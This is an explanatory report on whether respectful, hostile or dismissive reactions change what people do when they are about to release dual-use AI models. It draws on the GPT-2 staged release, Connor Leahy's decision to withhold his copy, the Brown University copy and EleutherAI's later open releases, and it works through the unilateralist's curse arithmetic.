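# Does respectful engagement change what people do when they are about to publish risky AI work?

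## What is the question, and why does one person's decision to publish matter?

Dual-use work in artificial intelligence (AI) is research, code or models that can serve both useful and harmful purposes. A model that writes fluent text can help with a grant application or a phishing email, and a network's owner or a thief can use a program that breaks into networks. Companies produce much of this work and have lawyers and review boards to check it. But some of it comes from one person or a small team, who alone decide whether to publish it. In this report, the releaser is whoever makes that decision.

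Other people usually hear of the work when the releaser announces a plan or posts the files. Some write a long email full of reasons. Others call the releaser reckless in front of thousands of readers, joke about it, or never respond. The question is whether the manner of the reaction changes what the releaser does next and, if so, how far a wish for status and recognition explains the change.

### The releaser's options

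A releaser can publish everything at once, delay, gate the work, withhold it, or withdraw it. Delay often means staged release, in which the releaser publishes smaller or weaker versions of a model first and watches for harm. Gating means giving access only to people who apply or accept conditions. Withdrawal means taking down or retracting work, or cancelling an announced release, since both reverse a public position.

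*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes specific middle options. A team can share a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) only with vetted outsiders, or it can announce that the work exists, explain the restriction, and release the files once the risk has fallen.

Once other people have downloaded a model's weights, there is no way to roll back all the copies, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the critical boundary at that point. A critic who writes before publication can therefore change much more than one who writes a week after.

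For *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito collected 54 papers in June 2026 that present AI agents able to carry out cyberattacks on their own. Twenty-one papers came with public code, six included the offensive prompts without the full code, and four listed the code as unavailable or gated for security reasons. The other 23 contain nothing about availability. Although 31 of the 54 mention the potential for misuse, only 15% report a concrete measure against it. Many of these researchers evidently knew their work could be misused and went ahead anyway, so a critic who only repeats that point may add little.

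### Kinds of response

Respectful engagement means taking the releaser seriously, giving reasons and not attacking the person. A respectful speaker can still disagree flatly, or even ask someone to delete a year's work. In a hostile response, the speaker condemns, insults or threatens the releaser. In a dismissive response, people mock or belittle the work or the concern behind it, or do not answer at all. Silence fits this last category imperfectly, because a releaser who asked for advice may read it as contempt when nobody saw the message.

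Each kind can occur in public or in private. Respectful engagement can take place in emails and calls as well as in open letters. Insults and threats can be sent privately, though the ones outsiders learn about are mostly public posts. Mockery is generally meant for an audience. Silence can be private, as when an email goes unanswered, or public, as when an announcement draws no comments. The channel may matter apart from the tone, because a releaser who gives way by email can keep the exchange quiet instead of backing down in front of peers.

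### GPT-2, February to November 2019

Much of the later discussion stems from GPT-2, a language model that the AI laboratory OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes a model with 1.5 billion parameters (learned numbers), trained only to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue an opening in the same style for a page or more, though a good sample usually took a few tries. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and mass-produce abusive posts, spam and phishing messages. It published a much smaller version with a technical paper but withheld the large model's weights, the training data and the training code.

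The announcement was fairly tentative. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and pointed to biotechnology and computer security as fields with older debates about responsible publication. It admitted that some researchers could reproduce and publish the model, but hoped to limit how many would do so at first. It also hoped to give the AI field time to discuss publication norms, a research community's shared expectations about what to publish, when and how.

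*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) gives the schedule that followed: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. (OpenAI's earlier posts put the three smaller sizes at 117, 345 and 762 million.) OpenAI spread the releases over nine months so that each size could be studied before the next came out, and outside partners did part of that work. A team at Cornell University, for instance, asked people to rate the credibility of the models' output. The 355-million model scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. It had also seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other developers had released larger models since August, and motivated people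 could build their own anyway.

Two groups of students had meanwhile made copies. Connor Leahy in Munich decided against publishing his after talking with researchers. A group at Brown University published theirs, partly to show that it was feasible, according to Solaiman and colleagues. A staged release can also fail without a decision to publish. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

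### The unilateralist's curse

OpenAI could keep a full-size model out of circulation only as long as every other capable group held back too. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic of them tends to decide for all. They give the example of Thomas Austin, who had a dozen or two rabbits shipped to Australia in 1859 and expected them to do little harm. Many other people could have imported rabbits, but only one of them had to think it was a good idea.

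In their model, a release has a true value, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N people estimates that value with an independent random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If each has a chance p of mistaking a harmful release for a beneficial one, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When the true value is one standard deviation of error below zero, p is about 16%, and with four people the chance that at least one goes ahead is roughly one half. Nobody in the model is selfish or careless, but the highest estimate determines whether the release happens, even if the average estimate is close to the truth.

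Suppose 20 people could each release a certain model, and each independently has a 10% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one of them releases it is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. If a patient critic talks one of them out of it completely, that chance falls to about 86%. If something such as a new publication norm instead halves everyone's chance to 5%, the chance of a release falls from 88% to about 64%. A critic working on one person at a time would have to win over about ten of the twenty to achieve the same reduction.

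That is discouraging for private persuasion, but critics usually write to someone who has announced a release, whose own chance of going ahead is closer to 100% than to 10%. If she would otherwise be certain to release the model, persuading her to stop cuts the risk from 100% to the 86% chance that one of the other nineteen releases it. That is a drop of about 14 percentage points, compared with less than two for persuading a random member of the crowd. Persuasion also reduces the risk more when the crowd is smaller. With only two capable people at 10% each, winning over one of them cuts the risk from 19% to 10%.

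All these figures assume that the 20 people decide independently, but real releasers read the same posts and watch each other. In the notes to an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) acknowledge that real people have overlapping information, different starting beliefs and only a rough idea of how many others there are, and that optimism bias would add to the risk. If all 20 rely on the same evidence, their errors coincide and the chance that anyone acts drops from 88% towards 10%. A single argument, good or bad, might then move the whole group.

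The model also leaves out imitation. OpenAI reported in August 2019 that the software company Hugging Face, and a joint team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, had adopted staged approaches similar to its own. If a decision to hold back may spread in this way, persuading one person is worth more than the model implies. A release, by contrast, undermines everyone else's restraint. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that malicious users can turn to the one unrestricted AI model and ignore the restricted ones. Bostrom and colleagues observe that science also gives honours and prizes for being first, which favours whoever does not wait.

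Bostrom and colleagues suggest three remedies. People can share their data and reasoning. Each person can lower her own estimate of the value of publishing, because her choice is decisive only if she is the most optimistic person in the group. Or each can go along with the group even if she still disagrees. Respectful engagement is mostly an attempt at the first remedy, and Bostrom and colleagues warn that people often still disagree after being fully briefed.

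They also raise an objection to their own advice. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries opposed them, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had imagined a vote among everyone with his security clearance. They reply that successful defiance may be more memorable than the failures, which seems fair but hard to check. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes their concession about mavericks. The objection affects how to use the arithmetic, not whether it is correct. Lowering the chance of release is a gain only if the release would do net harm, and a persuasive critic can be wrong about that.

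### What delay can buy

Delaying publication can be valuable even if somebody will eventually publish. Suppose the 10% in the example is a chance per year, spread evenly over time. If one of the 20 is ready to publish today and a critic persuades her to stop for good, the average wait until one of the other 19 publishes is about six months.

Whether a six-month delay helps depends on who gets delayed. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts from the premise that withholding a model delays only people who can't get something comparable elsewhere. A state agency or a well-funded criminal group may steal weights or use a foreign model, while the volunteers who maintain open-source software often cannot. In Commey's baseline scenario, which uses illustrative numbers rather than measurements, sophisticated adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute and defenders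 about 1.43, so restriction leaves the adversaries ahead for a time. But casual attackers have hardly any substitutes, so a release gives them nearly the whole capability and withholding does delay them. Solaiman and colleagues similarly expected GPT-2's staged release to affect mainly attackers of low and middling skill.

Commey also considers giving selected defenders a head start. This works only if they have protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. So if a releaser agrees to wait three months, the delay helps only if defenders use that time to prepare.

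### What a fair test of tone would hold constant

Suppose someone about to publish risky AI work withdraws it after receiving a courteous message. The courtesy may have had nothing to do with the decision, because at least four other factors tend to vary with a message's tone.

- The arguments. People who write politely often write at length and include facts that the releaser did not have, while an insult may contain no reason at all. A fair comparison would put the same arguments into both versions.
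- The speaker's standing. A careful letter from a researcher whom the releaser admires is itself a form of recognition, and the same words from a stranger are not.
- Leverage, which is power over the outcome that does not depend on persuasion, such as that of a hosting platform, employer, publisher or court. A friendly note from a platform that can delete the files is still a note from a platform that can delete the files.
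- The releaser's openness to persuasion. Critics may stay polite with someone who asks for advice and lose patience with someone who has brushed them off. Hostility would then go together with refusal even if it had no effect whatever.

In the cleanest experiment, one sender with no leverage would send the same arguments to releasers at the same stage of their work, in one of two tones chosen at random for each releaser. Stubborn and persuadable people would then be split about evenly between the two groups. The experimenter would have to record what the releasers published, because a releaser can thank a polite critic and still upload the files.

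A single case offers no such comparison, and events outside the conversation can mislead too. The day after OpenAI held GPT-2 back, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted largely with scorn. OpenAI released the full model nine months later, but that sequence doesn't show that scorn changed its decision. OpenAI had said in August that it planned to release the full model within a few months unless its partners' findings or signs of misuse changed its mind, and the reasons it gave in November concerned misuse, credibility and rival models.

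### Why the public cases are a selected sample

By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. So several teams had faced some version of the choice whether to release their model, and outsiders know very little about who advised them or in what tone. OpenAI itself had trouble working out whom to contact, and Solaiman and colleagues write that they were "largely unable" to learn the status of the various replication efforts.

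The political scientist Barbara Geddes argued in *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get* (1990) that researchers bias their conclusions when they choose cases by outcome. She re-examined three well-known studies in comparative politics, using cases chosen regardless of outcome, and each time reached a different conclusion from the original.

Both the tone of a response and its outcome affect what the public sees. When a private email persuades someone not to publish, outsiders see nothing, and when it fails they see only the release. A public pile-on leaves a record whether or not it works. Releasers who changed their minds and felt well treated have some reason to write about it, and those who gave in to threats probably have less. Published stories may therefore make courtesy look more effective than it is, while successes nobody hears about make it look less effective, and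 no one knows which error is larger. To find out, a researcher would have to list people with dual-use work ready to publish, do so before anyone knew what they would decide, and then ask all of them, including those who never published, which responses they had received.

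## Why did a student decide not to release his copy of GPT-2?

Connor Leahy, the Munich student who decided not to release his copy of GPT-2, explained his plans in writing before and after he changed his mind. He named the people who talked to him and said that one very friendly conversation had not persuaded him. This makes his case unusually informative, although most of what outsiders know about his motives comes from Leahy himself.

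### The copy and the deadline

In the spring of 2019 Leahy was a computer science undergraduate who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) he estimates that the project took him about 200 hours, mostly in April and May, and cost €600–800. Google provided the expensive part, specialised chips, through its TensorFlow Research Cloud programme, which lends them to researchers. When Leahy told the staff he was running short, they usually gave him more. The main training run took about a week.

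He could not make an exact copy without OpenAI's training code and data, so he collected web pages himself and guessed at some of the settings. He also chose a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) because the usual one needed too much memory.

On 6 June Leahy published this technical post with a much longer essay, *GPT2, Counting Consciousness and the Curious Hacker*. He had already put two smaller models online. One was the largest GPT-2 model anyone could download, slightly larger than the biggest version OpenAI had released by then. He said he would add the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1 July "if, and only if, no one shows me a convincing reason not to."

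In the long essay, which ran to about 11,000 words, Leahy argued that this technology might lead people to deal better with misinformation online. He returned to the idea in a 2021 podcast interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 038*. People often can't check a claim themselves, so they look at how many people they trust endorse it. That works fairly well in a small community, where someone who wants to spread a falsehood has to convince many people one by one. Online, a propagandist can fake the endorsements. Leahy suggested using cryptographic signatures, which let a reader verify who wrote or endorsed a message. If he was right about the weakness, one laboratory withholding one model would do little to fix it.

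He opened the essay by asking readers to prove him wrong. He gave them an email address, promised to retract anything they refuted, and later said he had read every message. Critics were therefore writing to someone who had asked to hear from them, and they had 25 days to do it. He could also no longer back out quietly. EEWorld, a Chinese electronics news site, reported the July date and his invitation to point out errors.

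### Two conversations

OpenAI contacted Leahy almost immediately, and Jack Clark, Alec Radford and Jeff Wu from the company talked with him for about an hour. In *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, the essay announcing his reversal, Leahy writes that they made no accusations, listened to his reasoning and helped him refine it. He learned that OpenAI had argued internally about its own decision on GPT-2 far more than its announcement suggested. Clark told him about possible dangers of the model and a little about how governments and intelligence agencies work. Leahy said he would always be grateful for their attitude, but after the call he "still wasn't really convinced to not release."

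He then talked with Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, and came away with the view that made him decide not to release his copy.

Leahy accepted that GPT-2 might be harmless, but he argued that someone would eventually build a truly dangerous model, and that researchers needed to develop shared habits of caution before then, while the stakes were still low. A career or a company's market share can depend on publishing first, so anyone who delays for the sake of safety is at a disadvantage, which is worse if colleagues ridicule the delay. Leahy concluded that researchers should respect each other's safety concerns even when the concerns turn out to be wrong, because otherwise everyone will race to publish and neglect safety. By this reasoning, publishing the model that OpenAI was withholding would have shown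 every other laboratory that withholding a model is pointless.

Leahy could accept all of this without changing most of his opinions. He wrote that he stood by most of what he had said, although some of his beliefs had weakened. He also reported that many of the people who wrote to him, perhaps a majority, were fully in favour of release, so he didn't base his decision on how many people were on each side.

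Leahy deferred to the one developer that had raised a safety concern, even though much of his audience would have published. This differs somewhat from the rule Bostrom and colleagues suggest, which is to go along with the group. Leahy's rule restrains releasers more strongly and comes close to giving any worried colleague a veto. Whether it is a good rule depends on how often people raise unfounded or self-serving concerns, which we can't learn from Leahy's case.

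Leahy gave a somewhat different account in another 2021 interview, The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 033*. He attributed the argument about future models to OpenAI, said he hadn't released his model because he had heard the company's arguments, and didn't mention MIRI. The essay he wrote within days of the conversations is probably more reliable about which of them changed his mind. But OpenAI had already raised publication norms in February, so Leahy could have encountered a version of the argument months before he set his deadline. He may have needed a fuller version, or to hear it from someone in conversation.

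### How weak the copy was

Leahy announced his reversal on 13 June, a week after the first essay. The same day he published *Addendum* (2019), a short post in which he admitted that his copy had largely failed. His original evaluation was badly flawed because he had let training and test data mix, used measures whose mathematics he didn't understand, and taken his published samples from a version about halfway through training. He blamed cold feet, saying he had acted rashly once he realised what he might have built. With OpenAI's help he now had reliable scores.

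| Test | What the model has to predict | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | text from Wikipedia articles | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | the last word of a passage, which readers can guess only from the whole passage | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| PTB (Penn Treebank) | text from newspaper articles | 36.51 | 202.29 |

The scores are perplexities, a measure OpenAI also used when it reported GPT-2's results, and lower is better. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. If it assigns probabilities p₁, …, p_N to the words that actually follow, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ), or one divided by the geometric mean of those probabilities. A model that always assigned the right word a probability of 10% would score 10. On LAMBADA, GPT-2 typically assigned the correct last word a probability of about 12%, while Leahy's copy assigned it less than 1%.

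Leahy doubted that his model's text was as dangerous as even that of OpenAI's smallest version, but he gave two reasons for caution. He believed he had found the faults in his set-up and that they were easy to fix, and he thought someone could save a good deal of computing by starting from his weights instead of training from scratch. The first reason was too optimistic, since he later wrote in the project's description, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, that he had never matched the original's performance and didn't know why. The second is plausible, but nobody tested it.

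Leahy gave up very little by withholding this model, because it was weak. In a comment under the essay, he explained that learning how weak it was had made him think he might as well release it, since most of the safety worries had gone. He called his final decision not to release it "mostly symbolic" and said he wanted to signal good faith before somebody else succeeded where he had failed.

### The dispute over his motives

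Ben Pace summarized these events on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, and described them as an encouraging example of people avoiding the unilateralist's curse. A commenter called 9eB1 was less impressed, and thought Leahy had changed his mind because others had made him feel valued, which 9eB1 believed is always why people change their minds.

Pace replied that the OpenAI call was evidence against this. Friendly people from a prestigious company had spent an hour talking with a student, and he still planned to release his model. Leahy had also promised to read feedback from everyone, whereas someone seeking status would have done better to court a few important people. Pace also found the reasons in the second essay clear and hard to spot in advance, which he thought unlikely in a piece written only for status.

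9eB1 then made the narrower claim that respectful treatment was a precondition for the change of mind, and that the arguments "probably" still had to be made. As evidence, 9eB1 cited Leahy's own essay, in which he described himself as having a depressive and paranoid streak and said he had expected OpenAI and everyone else to ignore him or turn on him. 9eB1 guessed that if Leahy had received the same argument on 4chan, an anonymous message board, with an insult at the front, he would have released the model out of spite. 9eB1 also pointed out that Leahy had told the public at great length that his model was important, and then it didn't work. An essay about withholding it on principle may have been the most flattering way out, and this may have influenced him without his noticing.

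Pace objected to the word "probably". He compared it to explaining a start-up's success by status and incentives, then adding that someone probably had to write code too. He agreed that respectful engagement is very important. But he thought Leahy would have responded to good arguments from rude people, because Leahy had replied substantively to mostly snide comments on Twitter, Hacker News and Medium.

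By the end, both thought that the arguments mattered and that the respect helped. They still disagreed about whether the same arguments would have worked without the respect.

### Which explanation fits

The OpenAI call is the best evidence in the case. It combined courtesy, attention from prominent people and serious arguments, but it didn't change the student's decision, so respect and recognition weren't enough that day. They might have worked more slowly, and the call may have made him more receptive to Shlegeris.

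Respectful treatment could have influenced Leahy's decision by giving him evidence for a premise of the argument he accepted, whether or not it also made him feel valued. The argument was for cooperating with cautious colleagues, which is a much better idea if they are sincere and likely to cooperate in return. Before the call, he thought OpenAI might ignore or antagonise him. Afterwards, he knew three people there who had treated him decently, and he knew that the company had agonised over its decision. The title *The Hacker Learns to Trust* fits this interpretation, though Leahy doesn't lay out the reasoning this way.

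The evidence on spite is weaker. Leahy received sneering comments, answered them seriously and didn't release, which someone who reacts to insults with defiance probably wouldn't have done. But the sneers reached him in the same week as the friendly calls. If OpenAI had mocked him and nobody else had offered to talk, he might well have behaved differently. There is also no sign that any of the rude commenters made the argument about future norms. The 4chan scenario is a guess based on priors, as 9eB1 said when presenting it.

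Saving face is harder to rule out as a motive. Someone with a disappointing model can avoid embarrassment by declaring it too risky to publish. But on the day Leahy announced his decision, he published the poor scores and a list of his own blunders, and linked to both in the announcement's first paragraph. Later that year he released the model and described it as inferior. Someone trying to hide a failure would not have done this. Leahy could still have admitted the failure but preferred to be remembered for a principled decision. Pace partly accepted this point. He had formed most of his views while believing the copy was full-strength, and he granted that a weak model made release less attractive to someone who cared about status.

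Leahy's comment that the failure had made him more inclined to release is evidence against 9eB1's theory. It deserves some weight because it is specific and not especially flattering. But he wrote it after the decision, in answer to a reader, and the theory allows for motives he wasn't aware of. Almost anything he said about himself would fit such a theory, so it is hard to refute, and his statements can't do much to support it either.

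Leverage explains little of Leahy's decision. OpenAI and MIRI had no control over his files. Google had lent him the computing power and might have had some influence, but Leahy says his conversations changed his mind.

If Leahy's 2019 account is roughly accurate, the argument about norms looks necessary, because he was leaning towards release after the call and leaned further that way when he learned that his copy was weak. Respect probably helped, but we can't tell whether it was also necessary without knowing how he would have reacted to Shlegeris's argument from a hostile stranger. The case may not generalise well, since most people about to release a model don't publish a deadline and ask to be talked out of it. Leahy's public appeal did lead to the decisive conversation, as Shlegeris confirmed to Pace that he would not otherwise have got in touch. This counts against the objection that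 Leahy should have written to OpenAI privately first.

### EleutherAI and the case for release

Leahy withheld his full-size model until OpenAI released its own in November 2019, and then published his. This was consistent with his argument in June, because OpenAI was no longer asking anyone to wait. His restraint had little practical effect. Even a good copy would not have stayed rare for long, since two master's students with no language modelling experience produced the Brown University version, according to *OpenGPT-2*.

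Leahy's next project is harder to reconcile with his reversal. In July 2020, thirteen months after deciding not to release his copy of GPT-2, he founded EleutherAI with Sid Black and Leo Gao. It was a chat server for people who wanted to build a public copy of GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter successor to GPT-2. OpenAI had restricted this model too, letting customers send it text and receive replies but not obtain the weights.

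In 2021, EleutherAI released GPT-Neo, whose larger version had 2.7 billion parameters, and GPT-J, which had about 6 billion. It released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion, in early 2022. Biderman, a researcher at EleutherAI, told the US Senate that three of its models had each been the largest open-source language model in the world when they came out.

EleutherAI gave several reasons for releasing its models. Leahy told VentureBeat that convincing machine-made content would get cheaper whether or not EleutherAI published anything. He said the most useful thing it could do was give academics and others without much money a model to study, instead of leaving everything inside industry laboratories. On its blog, EleutherAI listed six large models that well-funded organisations in several countries had already built. It also argued that the most dangerous 1% of actors would likely cause more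 than 99% of the damage from such technology. It said these actors could get the technology anyway, so withholding it would mostly deprive everyone else.

Leahy had a further reason as a safety researcher. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that the behaviour he wanted to study appeared only in large models. Some methods also require direct access to the weights. With them, a researcher can, for example, calculate how to adjust the numerical form of a prompt to improve the model's performance on a task, which a customer of OpenAI's service couldn't do. He thought GPT-3 was good to experiment on because it was advanced enough to teach researchers something about controlling later systems but still too weak to be catastrophic.

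The research argument is the strongest of these. EleutherAI judged the 99% figure likely but did not measure it. If it is roughly right, withholding a model does little to stop the worst actors. But according to Commey's analysis, withholding does slow casual attackers, so EleutherAI's conclusion depends heavily on those attackers doing almost no damage.

The appeal to inevitability is odder coming from Leahy, because it applied equally well to GPT-2 in June 2019. Other groups were able to make copies then, and he still held his back. EleutherAI's reasons mostly concern whether a release does harm directly. The argument that changed his mind in 2019 was that a release can make other developers less willing to be careful, which can happen even when the model itself does no direct harm.

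The two decisions are consistent if Leahy no longer saw OpenAI's restrictions as a sincere safety measure. By 2021, he said on the podcast, he basically didn't trust the company any more. He thought it had become far too commercial with GPT-3, and that the most dangerous thing it had done was to show everyone that simply making models larger works. Someone can respect other people's safety concerns without being obliged to protect a business model. Leahy did not put it in those terms, however, and OpenAI could reasonably have answered that providing access through a controlled service also limits misuse.

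### What lasted

In the same interview, Leahy still defended OpenAI's 2019 argument, though he no longer trusted the company. He thought OpenAI had been wrong about GPT-2 but had raised a reasonable concern, and that he had behaved badly by shaming people for it. He said most of the people he looked up to there had left. His goodwill from the 2019 call may have been towards individuals more than towards OpenAI, in which case the company would have lost it when they left.

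Clark was one of those who left, joining the rival developer Anthropic, and he has since reconsidered the decision to withhold GPT-2. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing AI forecasts to financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen and still get the timing badly wrong. Willison adds that by then anyone could train a GPT-2-class model for around $20. This counts against the claim that GPT-2 was dangerous, but it doesn't affect the argument that persuaded Leahy, which didn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous.

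Leahy has also denied that EleutherAI marked a return to publishing everything. After leaving the group to run Conjecture, an AI safety company he founded, he wrote that, at least under his leadership, EleutherAI had never favoured release in all cases. He said it published particular models for particular reasons, would not have released anything that advanced the most capable systems, and had delayed or withheld several discoveries it considered hazardous. Outsiders can't check the last claim because they don't know what those discoveries were.

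The released models partly fit his description, because the largest had about a ninth as many parameters as GPT-3. But their size was partly due to hardware limits. In 2021 Leahy said that the aim was a full-size equivalent of GPT-3 and that a chip shortage was delaying it. He could still argue that an open copy of a model OpenAI had announced a year earlier would not have advanced the frontier. But it would have made that level of capability much more widely available, which he had agreed not to do with GPT-2.

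He evidently saw no contradiction between worrying about future AI systems and spreading the current ones. Around the time GPT-J came out, he told The Jim Rutt Show that he expected general AI within five to fifteen years and feared that people would not be able to control it. He was also working at the time for Aleph Alpha, a German company that planned to sell large language models.

Leahy led Conjecture until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. He is now US director of ControlAI, which campaigns for laws against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. ControlAI says it has helped citizens send more than 195,000 messages to elected officials. In 2019 he was asking researchers to respect one another's caution voluntarily, whereas a legal ban would bind developers whether or not they were persuaded. He has feared advanced AI since at least 2021, including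 the years when he was releasing models, and there is no good evidence that the conversations of June 2019 led him to ControlAI.

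## What happens when releasers get no answer, or are mocked for holding back?

Ten weeks after Leahy decided to hold back his copy of GPT-2, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen put theirs online for anyone to download. They had recently finished master's degrees in computer science at Brown University. They had written to OpenAI beforehand, and they say nobody answered.

### The Brown University copy

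Gokaslan and Cohen started from the code for Grover, a similar model that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had built to study fake news. They kept most of its settings and, like OpenAI, trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Google donated the computing through the same programme that had supplied Leahy. In *OpenGPT-2* they value the donation at about $50,000 and add that someone willing to wait longer could pay much less by using slower machines. Unlike Leahy's copy, theirs worked, and it scored close to GPT-2 on most of their tests. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told WIRED that the figures suggested it was slightly less powerful than the original.

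They gave several reasons for publishing. OpenAI's plan relied on GPT-2 being hard to copy, but their own success in copying it suggested that many others could too. Gokaslan thought a high school student could probably do it with some guidance. They also argued that large language models were the best tools for spotting text that such models had written, so a public copy would help people building defences.

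Two days before Gokaslan and Cohen published their copy, OpenAI released its 774-million-parameter model, with a report suggesting that this version was roughly as good as the full one at writing fake news. The pair took the report's figures to mean that their copy would add little danger, if any.

The two accounts of the unanswered email differ on why the releasers sent it. According to WIRED, they tried to tell OpenAI about their work by contacting the lead author of the GPT-2 paper, and because he didn't reply, they missed whatever advice the company was giving to others in their position. In their own post, they mention several attempts to reach the paper's authors, but only to clarify details of the model and its evaluation. They don't ask whether they should publish in either account.

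A spokesperson for OpenAI said that the researcher "gets a lot of email" and that the policy team had been monitoring a separate address publicised in the company's blog posts. Solaiman and colleagues give an address, presumably the same one, and invite people whom language models might harm to use it. Two graduates with technical questions might not have thought the invitation was meant for them. The lead author, Alec Radford, had joined the call with Leahy, so a crowded inbox seems a likelier explanation for the silence than contempt.

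The pair did make contact with OpenAI on the day of the release, once a tweet about it was circulating. A week later Cohen was still critical, arguing in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying.

Cohen told WIRED he had received scores of messages, most of them along the lines of "Way to go." The praise came after the release, so it could have influenced the decision only if the pair expected it. But it suggests that publishing did little harm to their reputations, at least among the people who wrote. OpenAI doesn't seem to have resented the release either. Solaiman and colleagues thanked Gokaslan, Cohen and Leahy for their feedback in the final version of their report, in November, without distinguishing the two who had published from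 the one who had held back.

### How far the comparison with Leahy goes

| | Leahy, June 2019 | Gokaslan and Cohen, August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Approach to others | Public essay with a deadline 25 days away | Emails to the authors of the GPT-2 paper |
| What they asked for | Reasons not to publish | Technical details |
| Response before the decision | A call with OpenAI, then a talk with Shlegeris | None from OpenAI |
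| Largest GPT-2 version from OpenAI | 355 million parameters | 774 million parameters |
| Quality of the copy | Much weaker than GPT-2 | Close to GPT-2 |
| Decision | Withheld until OpenAI released its own | Published |

Leahy, who got attention, held his model back, while the people who got none published theirs. That fits the idea that engagement matters, but the cases differed in too many other ways for the comparison to test it. A full-size model was more than four times as large as OpenAI's biggest public version in June, but only about twice as large in August. Leahy also gave up less by withholding his model because it was a weak copy, and only he had invited people to change his mind.

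Gokaslan and Cohen received neither courtesy nor arguments, so their case can't separate the effects of the two. Even a prompt reply might not have been enough to dissuade them from releasing. OpenAI's call hadn't been enough to dissuade Leahy, and Gokaslan and Cohen had made no public appeal that might have drawn in someone like Shlegeris.

A reply could at least have suggested a compromise. Gokaslan and Cohen could have proved that GPT-2 was easy to copy by publishing their method, scores and samples while withholding the weights for a few months. They also wanted to help people building detectors, which this would not have done, though OpenAI might have put them in touch with some. Nobody knows whether they would have accepted the compromise.

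### The copies nobody published

By August, OpenAI had spoken with "more than five groups," and none of them had publicly released its copy. A group that had failed to reach OpenAI then released its own.

The pattern is suggestive but weak. If one of the seven groups was always going to publish, for reasons that had nothing to do with OpenAI, there was still a one-in-seven chance that it would be the group OpenAI had missed. Teams that are already cautious may also be more willing to talk, in which case the conversations didn't cause their restraint. And there may have been other groups that neither spoke to OpenAI nor published.

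OpenAI didn't name the groups or explain why they held back. The newsletter The Batch reported in *How to Share Dangerous AI* that some of them had chosen staged release. But OpenAI only mentioned that Hugging Face and the Grover team had taken staged approaches, and didn't say whether they were among these groups.

Caution is only one possible explanation for the rest. A company might keep a model private because it is worth money, and an academic team might be waiting for its paper to come out. Some copies may have been as poor as Leahy's. He may also be one of the "more than five". OpenAI says in a footnote that these conversations were difficult partly because they meant talking candidly about proprietary systems, which suggests that some groups had commercial reasons for secrecy. Nothing is public about the tone of the conversations.

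### Ridicule of OpenAI's caution

OpenAI had itself held back a release, and many people laughed at it. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time, later described the reaction in his newsletter *Import AI* (2024). He recalled that some people saw the decision as strange marketing for a trinket. Others thought it betrayed academic norms and the "open" in the company's name, or blamed clueless young people for making claims about a world they didn't understand.

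The accusations of marketing and naivety were about OpenAI's people more than its model, and the company could not easily refute them with data. There were also serious arguments for release. In the first days Howard looked for one that properly engaged with OpenAI's reasoning, found none, and wrote his own. He estimated that a month of computing to train the model would cost about $50,000, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. A foreign government trying to influence an election could easily pay this, while many of the small organisations that might build defences could not. But he also thought a sudden release would give nobody time to prepare, much like publishing a software flaw before anyone can fix it. He ended by saying he didn't know what OpenAI should do.

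Hugh Zhang argued in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (The Gradient, 2019) that tools for deception lose much of their power once the public knows about them. Photoshop hasn't destroyed society, he wrote, because everyone knows photographs can be fake. He also worried that other laboratories would copy OpenAI's secrecy and that outsiders wouldn't be able to check researchers' claims. Zhang praised the research, thanked OpenAI for raising the question, and suggested that it commit to a release date if it really wanted a delay.

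Zhang had also judged the model's unselected samples from the wrong page. Radford pointed this out, and Zhang added a correction conceding that those samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked ones than he had claimed. So a civil exchange changed what a critic had published, though only on a point of fact.

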